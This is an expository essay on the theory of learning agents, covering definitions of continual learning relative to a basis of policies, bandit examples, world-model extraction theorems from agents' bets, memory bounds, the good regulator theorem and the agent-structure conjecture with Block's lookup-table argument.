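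The 60/40 bandit is not a continual problem relative to the constant policies, because "always arm 1" is both optimal and in the basis. Suppose instead that a secret coin flip determines whether the machine behaves like the 60/40 or the 40/60 bandit, and that we measure performance by long-run average reward. The tally player earns 0.6 per round either way. A player who commits to one arm after some history might have the wrong one, because no finite history rules out either bandit. It would then earn 0.2 less per round forever, so its expected average is below 0.6. None of the best players ever commits, so the problem is continual even though the machine never changes. It would not be continual if we counted the tally player as having stopped because it settles with probability 1.

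Abel and colleagues illustrate their definition with a changing environment. It contains ten small worlds and switches between them with probability 0.001 per step, and the agent gets no signal when this happens. The agent keeps a table of estimated values for its actions. Each base policy follows one such table, except that it acts at random 15% of the time. The researchers compared an agent that always updates its table with a step size of 0.1 with one whose step size shrinks to zero. The agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average over 250 runs. The researchers call this result unsurprising, and the experiment mainly demonstrates how to apply the definition.

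### The same agent with a different basis

If we add the tally player to the basis, the player agrees with a base policy from the empty history onwards, so it has stopped learning before the first round. Any agent reaches a basis that contains it. Similarly, adding all the best agents to the basis turns a continual problem into an ordinary one, provided some available agent is neither optimal nor already in the basis.

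"Always arm 1" also counts as a continual learner if the basis consists of two scripts that alternate between the arms, one starting with arm 1 and the other with arm 2. It matches the first script in odd rounds and the second in even rounds, so it switches between them forever. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has infinitely many bases that generate it without containing it.

They consider the objection that this makes their definition vacuous, and reply with the conjecture that any definition of continual learning will probably have to rest on some arbitrary reference object. One way to test this conjecture is to look for a definition that needs no basis.

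*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) comes close to a definition of learning. It considers agents with finitely many memory states. An agent's behaviour has converged when the minimum number of states needed to reproduce its future behaviour can no longer fall. The player who tries each arm 50 times needs many states while counting and very few after choosing an arm.

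This number never rises, because a machine that reproduces all future behaviour also reproduces the part after any later step. A whole number can't keep falling forever, so every finite agent eventually converges in this sense. Tsetlin's ten-state automaton needs all ten states throughout, so it has converged from the first round, although it never stops switching arms in the 60/40 bandit. We therefore can't define continual learning as a failure to converge in this sense, because no finite agent would qualify. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

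Abel and colleagues also reply that designers don't choose a basis arbitrarily. Someone who builds a neural network of a certain size has chosen a set of possible behaviours, one for each setting of the weights, and the training procedure is the learning rule. Hardware limits both choices.

This is reasonable for a given design, but one system can have more than one natural basis. Wang and colleagues trained a network on bandit problems and then froze its weights. Relative to the constant policies, the frozen network searches during every game. Relative to the policies it can follow under different weights, it stopped searching when its weights were frozen. People who disagree about whether such a network still learns may be using different bases. Control engineers face the same choice when they decide which of a controller's variables count as adjustable parameters.

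The definition has content, but "this agent is learning" is incomplete until we say which behaviours count as not learning. Once we do, a premise about the agent's competence may already imply that it keeps learning. For the machine with the hidden coin, we inferred from a player's long-run earnings of 0.6 per round that it never commits to an arm. The reverse inference fails because the player who alternates between the arms never commits either, yet wins only half its rounds.

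### Learning rules over the agent's state

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) makes the basis more concrete. Its agent sorts histories into finitely many states in a fixed way. A policy assigns action probabilities to each state, and a learning rule selects the next policy based on the whole history. The basis is the set of policies. The learning rule can select policies at random, so the two constant policies now generate the coin-flipping player too.

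This separates two ways history can affect an action. The agent is just reacting if a new observation changes its state but not its policy, and it is learning if the policy changes. The distinction still depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state includes the tally, limited to a finite range, a single fixed policy can map each tally to the right arm.

Bowling and Elelimy also object to judging an agent by an optimal policy that it produces at the end of training. In continual learning, they write, "all past experience is training, and all future experience is testing". They propose to judge an agent by whether it would have done better to change its policies in some systematic way, which they call a *deviation*. An example is "replace whatever policy you were going to use with always arm 1". The regret for a deviation over T steps is

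(1/T) · sum over t of [ return from step t with the deviation − return from step t without it ]

Each return is a discounted sum of rewards over a limited number of future steps, starting from the agent's actual history at step t. An agent is *hindsight rational* for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them goes to zero in every environment.

In the box with two buttons, where each coin makes the other button the paying one, an agent that always presses the left button earns at most one coin. Its total differs by at most one coin from that of a separate agent that always presses the right button, so the average difference goes to zero. But at almost every step, the first agent could have earned a coin by switching to the right button. Its regret for that deviation therefore stays near one coin, which correctly counts against it under the criterion.

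The criterion penalizes permanent mistakes less. If the agent in the two-door example opens the wrong door, no later deviation would help, so only the first step adds to the sum, and dividing by T makes the regret vanish as T grows. Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that their measure can't simply rank agents, because different agents end up in different situations. They recommend using it to judge whether an agent adapts well to the situations it meets.

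If the deviations include switching to each constant policy, a hindsight-rational agent has to keep learning relative to those policies. Suppose that, after some history, the agent would pull arm 1 forever, whatever happened. Some environment can produce this history and then reward only arm 2, and in that environment the agent's regret doesn't go to zero.

### Limits on computation as a reason to keep learning

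Kumar and colleagues give a reason for continual learning that doesn't require defining it separately. Their agent should maximise its long-run average reward with limited computation per step. In most of their analysis, the limit is a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The limit and the environment then determine whether the best such agent keeps learning.

They return to the price predictor and suppose that electricity prices follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large network can learn both patterns and then has nothing left to learn. A small network that can hold only one pattern has to relearn the current one each time the season changes. They compare this to a person who has to work out how to fill in the same tax form every year.

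The same effect occurs in a bandit problem when the player has two bits of memory. Suppose summer and winter alternate every 90 rounds and the player can see which season it is. In each season, one arm always wins and the other always loses, but the player doesn't know which, and the winning arm may differ between seasons. A player with two bits can store a favourite arm for each season and change it after a loss. This player loses at most twice, however long the game lasts. Robbins's player has only one bit, and it loses at the start of every new season if the winning arms differ.

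If the basis is the four policies that assign an arm to each season, the two-bit player settles on one of them. The one-bit player never does, because its first pull in each season differs from the rest. This matches how Kumar and colleagues classify the large and small networks. If the basis were instead the two constant policies, both players would count as continual learners, since both keep changing arms with the seasons.

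Average reward also changes how we should judge forgetting. Researchers often test whether an agent can still do old tasks after learning new ones. Kumar and colleagues point out that forgetting information does no harm if it will never be useful again, and little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly. An agent may do better by predicting which information it will need again and keeping that in its limited memory.

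They expect regret to persist in continual learning because the agent can't keep all the information that would help it. Finite automata have the same problem in almost every bandit. When coins keep being replaced, faster learners also earn a higher average reward, because every replacement gives them another chance to gain from their speed.

On this account, an agent keeps learning mainly because its resources are limited. The seasons follow the same rules for both players, and the one-bit player keeps relearning only because it can't store the answer.

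### The case for continual learning in deployment

Behdin and colleagues apply these ideas to deployed systems. They argue that designers too often train an agent, freeze it and wait for its performance to drop before training it again. Their proposal covers what they call *measurable deployment*, in which an agent has too few resources to find an optimal policy but still receives a reliable reward signal. They think most deployed systems need to keep learning, unlike a checkers program that already plays perfectly.

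They give four reasons why a deployed agent's situation changes. An agent can change its own environment, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. The environment can also change by itself through wear, the seasons or new regulations. The people in charge can change the goals. Finally, the agent will meet situations that its training didn't cover.

Their examples include Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers train new versions on users' responses in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. Behdin and colleagues report that it made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. They also discuss the system Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers with riders. It updates its value estimates from the outcomes of its own matches and reportedly adds more than $30 million in revenue a year.

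These examples show that companies can run such systems profitably. They are weaker evidence that the agents had to keep learning, because the reported gains don't separate the effect of continued updates from the effect of training on real users' feedback. A model trained on the same feedback and then frozen might have achieved part of the gain.

An agent has to keep searching only if its situation keeps changing in ways that no single base policy can handle. Behdin and colleagues reason that the best agent can't stop searching if no available fixed policy is optimal, but this weaker condition isn't enough. Suppose arm 2 gives a reward only in the first round, arm 1 gives one in every later round, and we add up discounted rewards. Neither constant policy is optimal, yet the best player pulls arm 2 once and then arm 1 forever, with no need to keep searching. The four reasons make it plausible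 that many systems face the kind of continual change that does require searching, but someone has to check this for each system.

It also depends on which policies we count as fixed. Behdin and colleagues accept this and give the example of a small network with 64 adjustable numbers. The network settles on one policy and stops learning if its training step size falls to zero, but it continues learning if another procedure keeps adjusting the step size and never lets it reach zero. But if the available policies include frozen networks with memory, one of them might respond to a rusting joint by estimating the friction from recent movements. Behdin and colleagues agree that in-context learning can count as continual learning, but leave open whether a limited context lets an agent explore and work out which earlier actions led to a reward.

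They also concede that periodic retraining is a learning rule. They object that people outside the agent usually decide when and how to retrain it, which limits the updates to what those people notice and understand. Moving these decisions into the agent may make it adapt faster, but it also removes a chance for someone to catch a bad update.

Safety is the most serious objection they discuss, since engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before deploying it. They reply that the world changes, so a frozen policy may become unsafe or need people to step in. This shows that freezing has risks, but not that continued learning is safer. If an agent reacts only to its latest observation, engineers can test it on every possible observation if there are few enough, but an agent that reacts to its whole history soon has too many possible histories to test. Behdin and colleagues recommend monitoring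 such agents while they run and keeping a fallback policy ready.

There is also little evidence yet that one agent can do everything that long deployments might require. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) starts from the 2023 definition, adds conditions on resources and testing, and lists ten desirable properties. It reports that no known published evaluation shows a single agent with all ten in this setting. The paper doesn't treat its list as a new definition of learning, because an agent could learn continually without some of these properties, and having all of them wouldn't prove that it learns continually.

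## World-model theorems and what they assume about the agent

Several recent theorems assume that an agent does well and conclude that it must contain a world model, or that its memory must keep certain histories apart. Some of the papers describe such an agent as having learned. Whether learning plays any part in the results depends on whether the agent must succeed in one environment or several and, if several, whether it knows in advance which one it is in.

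### One environment and many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers a single environment with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals the agent receives are to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and the number of goals in the sequence is its *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault.

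The policy takes the goal as an extra input, so it is a function from histories and goals to actions. Richens and colleagues assume that it is deterministic. Their competence premise is that, for every goal of depth up to n,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) · highest possible probability of success

Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate. If the best possible policy completes a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must complete it at least 72% of the time. They conclude that the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability, with limited error, and they call this set of estimates a world model.

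### How bets reveal the probabilities

To estimate P(s′ | s, a) for one transition, we choose some other action b, a number of attempts N and a threshold k. We then give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- take action a first, and then see the transition happen at most k times in N attempts;
- take action b first, and then see it happen more than k times in N attempts.

In each attempt, the agent goes to state s and takes action a. Its first action only places a bet. The agent can't improve its odds later, because every attempt succeeds with the same probability P.

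An optimal agent bets on "more than k" successes when k is low and switches to "at most k" at the median number of successes. To estimate P, we can raise k from 0 until the agent switches, then divide that k by N. A goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1, so 50 attempts need depth 101. Here are the bets around the median when P = 0.5.

| k | Chance of at most k successes in 50 | Chance of more than k | First action if δ = 0.1 |
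|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.336 | 0.664 | b |
| 24 | 0.444 | 0.556 | b |
| 25 | 0.556 | 0.444 | a |
| 26 | 0.664 | 0.336 | a |

With δ = 0.1, the agent may take the worse side only if that side is at least 0.9 times as likely to win as the better one. At k = 24 the ratio is 0.8, so the agent has to take action b. At k = 25 it has to take action a. The estimate is 25/50, which is exactly right.

The general guarantee is weaker because it has to cover every case:

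|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075.

Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but if it does at least this well up to depth 901, the error bound is 0.075. The bound is weak for rare transitions. If P = 0.001, the error at depth 101 can be nearly five times P, so the agent need not know that the transition is possible.

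Richens and colleagues prove that nothing similar holds for agents whose goals concern only the next state. If such an agent prefers action a to action b for reaching s′, we learn only that a is at least as likely to work, which is consistent with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or of 0.2 and 0.1.

The proof needs competence at only about n of these bets for each transition, although the premise assumes competence at every goal of depth n. Because general agents don't perform equally well on all tasks, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) defines a separate set of goals for each transition. An agent that is reliable on one of these sets has an accurate estimate of the corresponding transition, however it performs on other goals.

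Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction on agents that violated their premise. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more so as the agents mastered deeper goals.

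### A model that nobody had to learn

According to the paper's abstract, a sufficiently general agent "must have learned a predictive model of its environment". But the premise is about a finished policy and includes no earlier time when the agent lacked the model.

Suppose an engineer measures how often a robot's wheels slip and types the number into its planning program. A second robot starts without the number and arrives at the same policy after a month of practice. Both robots meet the theorem's premise, and the extraction gives the same estimates for both. The theorem shows that the policy contains information about the environment, but not where it came from.

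Richens and colleagues also conclude that an agent can't be trained for long tasks without learning a world model. This is reasonable when the designers don't know the transition probabilities. If the untrained policy contains no information about the environment and the trained policy does, the policy must have gained that information during training. In their experiment, the records of random behaviour were the only possible source, but we know this from how they built the agents. To derive "learned" from the theorem, we have to add a premise about the untrained policy.

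One such premise is that the same starting point would also have led to success in other environments. No fixed set of numbers an engineer typed in could achieve that. This suggests requiring one policy to do well in more than one environment.

### The same policy in two environments

The answer follows from Richens and colleagues' definitions, although they don't consider this case. Suppose two environments have the same states and actions, but the transition from s to s′ under action a has probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in.

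Even a bet on a single attempt is now a problem. The agent must first take action a if it expects the transition to fail, or action b if it expects the transition to succeed. At that point its history contains only the starting state, which is the same in both environments, so a deterministic policy places the same bet in both. In one of them it wins with probability 0.1, while the best policy wins with probability 0.9. The deterministic policy's failure rate there is at least 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 89%.

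Bets on more attempts make matters worse.

| Attempts | Threshold k | Chance that the right bet wins | Chance that the wrong bet wins | Lowest worst-case failure rate, deterministic | Lowest worst-case failure rate, any policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 89% | 44% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 97% | 49% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 99% | 50% |

The last column is for a policy that chooses its bet by a fair coin flip. No policy, deterministic or randomised, meets the premise in both environments with δ = 0.1.

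The extraction also shows that the premise cannot hold across a class of environments unless they are all nearly alike. The extraction takes only the policy as input, so one policy gives one set of estimates. If the policy met the premise in two environments, these estimates would have to be close to the true probabilities of both. At depth 101 with δ = 0.1, probabilities near one half could then differ between the two environments by at most about 0.15.

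As with the two doors, more memory would not help. An agent could tell the environments apart after trying the transition a few times, and would then do well in either, but it has to place the bet before then. So the robot with the engineer's number satisfies the premise, but an agent that has to learn the probabilities as it acts does not.

### Giving the agent time to explore

To include agents that have to find out which environment they are in, we can let them explore before the goals arrive. The premise could then be that in every environment of the class, after exploring for m steps, the agent has a failure rate of at most δ for all goals of depth up to n, with probability at least 1 − ε. The ε is necessary because even a good agent can have misleading experiences.

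Trying the transition five times is almost enough to tell the two environments apart. If the agent assumes P = 0.9 after three or more successes and P = 0.1 otherwise, it is right with probability 0.991.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues still applies, but only to the policy the agent follows after a given history h. If h was not misleading, the agent meets the theorem's original premise from then on, and its bets reveal the transition probabilities of its environment. The recovered model is therefore a function of h.

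Consider an agent that gives each environment a prior probability of one half and updates with Bayes' rule. Suppose we interrupt it at different times, offer it bets on the next 50 attempts, and require it to perform within 10% of the best policy, as measured by its own beliefs.

| Tries before the bets | Estimate of P that the extraction returns |
|---|---|
| None | Anything from 0.18 to 0.82 |
| Five, with three or more successes | 0.9 |
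| Five, with two or fewer successes | 0.1 |

In the first row, the agent expects either about 5 successes or about 45. Any threshold between those numbers makes the bet almost fair, so the agent can change sides nearly anywhere in that range. The extraction returns a number that describes neither environment. Richens and colleagues mention a version of their theorem in which the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, and the extraction recovers that model. That version assumes the agent believes in one set of transition probabilities, which an agent undecided between two sets does not.

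Exploration takes much longer if P can have any value. We saw that when P = 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101 must change sides at exactly k = 25. If it bets according to its own estimate of P, the estimate must be within about 0.01 of the true value. Getting that close 95% of the time takes roughly 10,000 tries, so the exploration period would have to be far longer than the goals.

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) considers an environment that stays fixed within an episode but varies between episodes. The agent knows its task but has to infer the environment from its history. History is therefore useful even if the agent can see the full physical state, because past transitions help to identify how the environment works. Zhu's objective is the expected reward averaged over environments and tasks. Choices the agent makes before any exploration count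 in that average, but they don't have to turn out well in every environment.

Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that where nobody can feasibly learn a model in advance, an agent will need to do some learning from experience while it operates, and that its learning speed will be limited by how fast it can interact with the world. Their premise doesn't cover the period when the agent is still learning.

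### Agents that know what has changed

An earlier theorem does involve many environments. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a single decision in an environment that someone may have altered. They conclude that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of alterations must have learned a model of what causes what.

Suppose a doctor uses a test result to decide whether to treat a patient. The right decision is to treat the sick and leave the healthy alone. The test is correct for 90% of patients, sick or healthy. If half of all patients are sick, a positive result means a 90% chance of illness, so the doctor should treat. If only 1% are sick, a positive result means an 8% chance, so the doctor should not.

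Richens and Everitt assume a policy with low regret for each alteration, or *shift*. They recover the causal model from these policies by mixing shifts in different proportions and finding where the decision changes. Here, we could gradually reduce the share of sick patients. The doctor stops treating positive results when the share falls below 10%, so a positive result must be nine times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. If every policy is optimal, this method identifies the exact model of everything that affects the outcome, in all but a few finely balanced cases. If the policies have small regret, it identifies an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

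Because there is a separate policy for each shift, something has to select the right one. Richens and Everitt say that the case in which the agent knows which shift has occurred is idealised. The doctor in this theorem has in effect been given the current share of sick patients. A doctor with a handbook containing one page for each possible share would meet the premise without ever having to notice that the share had changed.

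A doctor who knows only the current patient's test result has to follow the same rule whether half the patients are sick or only 1% are. "Treat if positive" is the best rule when half are sick. When 1% are sick, it is right for 90% of patients, while never treating is right for 99%. To do well in both situations, the doctor has to detect the shift by remembering earlier patients' results. Among 20 patients, we would expect about ten positive results in the first situation and two in the second.

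The theorem therefore implies nothing about memory, since a single decision has no earlier steps to remember. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats the case in which the agent isn't told which shift has occurred. Its planner maintains a belief state over both the current state and the shift.

Knowledge of shifts does support a stronger conclusion. Richens and colleagues note that transition probabilities don't always determine which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. An agent can achieve every goal in one environment without knowing which caused which, but it may need to know when someone alters one of them.

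### Randomised agents and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume a deterministic agent that fully observes its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

For randomised agents, Cifuentes must require a failure rate δ below one half. An agent that places every bet by a fair coin flip wins half the time, which is always at least half as often as the best policy. It therefore meets the premise with δ = 0.5 on these bets, but an observer can learn nothing about the odds from its choices. When δ is below one half, the agent must favour the better side whenever the odds are uneven enough. For P = 0.5, depth 101 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's error bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent.

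Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. In each bet, the agent chooses between trying for some number of successes in a row and trying for some number of failures in a row. If the probability of success P is 0.1, then 21 failures in a row have probability 0.109 and 22 have probability 0.098. An optimal agent therefore prefers 21 failures to a single success, but prefers a single success to 22 failures. These two choices alone place P between 0.099 and 0.103.

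Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomised agents still holds when the agent receives only observations but the goals refer to the true states, even if every state looks the same. An optimal agent can use all its knowledge to choose the first action and then move at random. Since the goals have no deadline, it will eventually reach s and take action a there as often as necessary, without knowing that it has done so.

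Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and points out that an agent need not know the underlying world if the goals refer to observations instead. A time penalty might also invalidate the result, because moving at random is slow.

The blind agent is another reason to doubt the word "learned". If every state looks the same, the agent's observations contain no information about P, so any such agent that meets the theorem's premise must have got its model from somewhere else, such as its designer or a training signal that depended on the true states.

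It doesn't imply much memory either. On these bets, an agent that moves at random needs to remember only whether it has made its first move. The same is true of the deterministic agent in the original theorem, which can always head for s and take action a there. Other goals require more memory. For example, a robot that must visit the kitchen, the hall and then the kitchen again has to remember how far it has got. But the extraction doesn't test this memory, because it uses only the agent's first actions.

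### Histories that a competent agent cannot merge

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves results about memory by offering the bets later, after the agent already has a history.

A *test* consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a possible outcome, such as "turn left, and the exit is there". The agent bets for or against the outcome, the actions are carried out whichever way it bet, and it succeeds if it bet correctly. Nayebi measures regret as the shortfall in the probability of success, divided by the best possible probability. If the outcome has a 75% chance, betting against it succeeds 25% of the time, and the regret is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 2/3. In general, if the better side has probability 1/2 + γ, a wrong bet has regret

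c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

The agent's memory is some function M of the history, and its bets depend on the history only through M. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, and a test has at least a 75% chance of succeeding after the first but at most a 25% chance after the second. If M is the same for both, the agent bets on success with the same probability x after each. It therefore bets on the less likely outcome with probability 1 − x after the first history and x after the second. That is half the time on average, which gives an average regret of at least 1/3.

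Nayebi's Theorem 5 extends this to random pairs of histories and random tests. Let q be the probability that M merges the two histories while the test calls for opposite bets with a margin of at least γ. Then

average regret ≥ q · c(γ) / 2

With γ = 0.25 and q = 0.3, regret is at least 0.3 · (2/3)/2 = 0.1. Conversely, if we measure an average regret of 0.04, the agent merges such histories in at most 12% of cases.

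A finite automaton's regret in a bandit grows for a similar reason, since it has to treat some very different histories alike. But Nayebi's theorem doesn't require the number of histories to grow, and it identifies which ones the agent must distinguish.

It also covers the case that the premise of Richens and colleagues excludes. Suppose a hidden coin flip selects P = 0.9 or P = 0.1, and the agent tries the transition once before it bets on the next try. The next try succeeds with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82 after a success and 0.18 after a failure. If both histories end in the same state, an agent that forgets the result has an average regret of at least 0.39. So to do well when it has to find out which value of P applies, this agent must remember the result of the first try. Nayebi derives a general result of this kind for hidden regimes. If a change of regime reverses a confident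 bet, an agent with low enough regret must have a memory that responds to the change.

Nayebi's premise is weaker than that of Richens and colleagues in one respect, because it limits only the average regret over a set of bets. An agent may fail badly at a few of them. But the conclusion then depends on the tests. The agent can merge any two histories that no test distinguishes, and bets with nearly even odds reveal very little.

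Fair bets also don't reveal everything about the agent's predictions, since it will bet on an outcome whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi proves that, with hidden states, even the agent's choices on all such bets may not determine the underlying probabilities. One can recover them by letting the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the bet to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, it is acting as if the outcome's chance were between 70% and 80%.

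### Data that arrive before the task

A theorem from 2021 uses a similar idea to explain why an agent would store probabilities. In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, they proved only that a regulator that performs optimally, with no unnecessary randomness, always takes the same action in the same state of the system. This is true even of a regulator that just copies its input. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the original theorem describes a regulator's behaviour but not its internal structure.

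In Wentworth's repaired version, data arrive in two rounds. The regulator sees the first round and chooses what to keep in a memory M. The second round determines which of many games the regulator will play, and it must act using only M and the second round. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays optimally and that M contains as little information as possible. The set of games must also be rich enough that, whenever two sets of first-round data imply different probabilities for the state of the system, the best action differs in at least one game.

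Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the belief state given the first-round data. If two sets of data imply the same distribution, the same actions are best in every game, so a minimal memory merges them. If they imply different distributions, some game requires different actions, so the memory must distinguish them.

For example, suppose a hidden switch is up or down with equal probability, and the regulator gets three readings, each correct 75% of the time. There are eight possible sequences of readings but only four possible beliefs, because the order of the readings doesn't matter.

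| Readings that indicate "up" | Sequences | Probability that the switch is up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.036 |

The regulator then learns the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the switch is up, and decides whether to buy. If the price can be anything between 0 and 1, the regulator needs to distinguish all four beliefs. At a price of 0.9, for instance, it should buy after three "up" readings but not after two. If the price is always 0.5, it only has to remember whether most readings were "up", so two memory values are enough. Varying the price has the same effect as Nayebi's lotteries.

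So an agent has a reason to store a full belief state when it doesn't yet know what it will use the information for. But this conclusion assumes that M is minimal. A regulator that remembers the exact sequence of readings performs just as well without needing to compute the belief state. Nayebi's theorem doesn't assume minimality, so it only establishes which histories the memory must separate, not that the memory merges the rest.

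### How the memory changes from step to step

Nayebi's and Wentworth's theorems concern an agent's memory when the agent uses it. Neither covers how the agent formed that memory. An agent that updates its memory step by step may need more memory during the updates than for the final decision.

Suppose the ticket always costs 0.5, but the regulator receives the three readings one at a time and can't look back. At the end, two memory values are enough. After two readings, it needs three, for "two up", "two down" and "one of each", because the third reading matters only if the first two differ. With 101 readings, two values are still enough at the end, but after 50 readings the regulator must distinguish all 51 possible counts of "up". A theorem about what the regulator remembers when it buys the ticket wouldn't show how much more it had to remember earlier.

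We could apply a theorem at every step, with tests that depend on the exact count, to establish that the memory distinguishes the counts throughout. This still wouldn't determine the update rule, because a counter, a Bayesian calculation and a full list of past results can all lead to the same bets, as with the two-armed player.

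## The agent-structure conjecture and lookup tables

The theorems about world models and memory leave open how an agent updates its knowledge and how it uses that knowledge to choose actions. A more ambitious conjecture is that a sufficiently competent agent must also have a particular internal design.

*Agent structure problem*, from the agent-theory research group Dovetail, traces the recent interest in this idea to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, made the question more specific. He wants to show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement of this kind with a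 proof.

Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a component that takes a goal, returns a plan and otherwise interacts little with the rest of the system. The world model is another component, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. A proof that the system merely behaves as if it had these components would not count, and Wentworth says the original good regulator theorem, among other results, fails for this reason.

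### Altair's formalisation

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, sets out the quantities that a theorem would have to relate. A policy has an internal state m from a set M. At each step it receives an observation o, which is 0 or 1, and then computes

m′ = Φ(m, o)

action = act(m′)

These two functions correspond to the update rule ψ and the action rule α in the reduction, so M is the set of agent states.

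We run every policy π in every environment of a class. A policy's performance over the whole class up to time t is perf(π, t), and its description length, or the size of its program, is len(π). Its degree of agent structure is struct(π), which might be 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent.

Altair thinks the most natural measure of performance is expected utility, which requires a probability for each environment. The class of environments then reduces to a single environment with a hidden state, as it did for the Bayesian bandit player.

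Now keep only the policies whose description length is at most n and whose performance at time t falls short of the ideal by at most δ. Altair hopes for a function ε such that all of them satisfy

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

where, for every n, ε goes to zero as t grows and δ shrinks. (The post has δ going to infinity, but since δ is a shortfall, it must mean zero.)

A program whose shortfall goes to zero over time stays in the set however strict we make t and δ, so if the conjecture is true, its degree of agent structure must be exactly 1. A single such program with a lower degree would refute the conjecture.

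Exceptions to the conjecture are easy to find in some environment classes. In Altair's example of mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the end. The rule is short and contains no model of the maze, so the conjecture needs a more diverse class. The broadest possible class doesn't work either, because it contains traps that no policy can learn to avoid. Wentworth warns against "disproofs" that rely on very general environments, and compares them to "proofs" that learning is impossible because an arbitrary function would take exponentially many examples to learn.

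Altair says that this isn't yet a conjecture in the mathematical sense, because most of the objects in it are undefined. Most importantly, nobody has said how to compute struct(π). The working idea is that an agent has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. The world model "starts out ignorant" about which world it is in and updates as observations arrive. Learning is therefore part of the conclusion, though the premise covers only performance and description length.

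Dovetail's page *Agent* argues informally that a system needs some kind of world model to succeed in different environments. A sequence of actions that improves matters in one environment may make them worse in another, so the system must use its observations to find out which one it is in, and that requires a model.

As with the 60/40 and 40/60 bandits, however, a table that maps histories to actions can succeed in both. The same problem affects measures of how much information a policy contains about its environment. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) shows that an optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions. The result depends only on which policy is optimal, so it also holds for a policy stored as a list.

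### Any learner can become a table

Altair raises the lookup table as an obvious problem for the conjecture. For any policy that performs well up to time t, some table performs equally well, even though it has no world model, planner or values.

Suppose a player makes 20 decisions, the first of them before any observation, and each observation is a win or a loss. Each decision needs twice as many rows as the one before, so the table has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 rows. If we also listed the histories this player never produces, we would need about 370 billion rows.

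A player who counts the pulls and wins of each arm stores only four numbers. Before the last decision each is at most 19, so together they fit into 20 bits. The program that reads the table needs no more working memory, because it only has to store its current row number, and numbering about a million rows also takes 20 bits. The two policies differ in the size of their fixed part, since the table takes about a million bits, one for each action, while the counting rule fits into a short program.

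The two programs also need different amounts of working memory in longer games. After 1,000 rounds, the counting player needs 40 bits, while the program that reads the table needs about 1,000 bits to record its position in the table.

Block (1981) had already imagined such a table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. At each turn, a machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as its conversation with the human judge so far, and prints the next line. It can answer anything sensibly for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

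The machine would even pass a test of learning. If the judge teaches it a made-up word and half an hour later asks it to use the word, it answers correctly, because the programmers listed that conversation too.

Block estimates that such a list might contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. That size isn't a problem for Block, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and only needs the machine to be logically possible. The size matters more for the agent-structure conjecture, which is meant to apply to systems that people might actually build.

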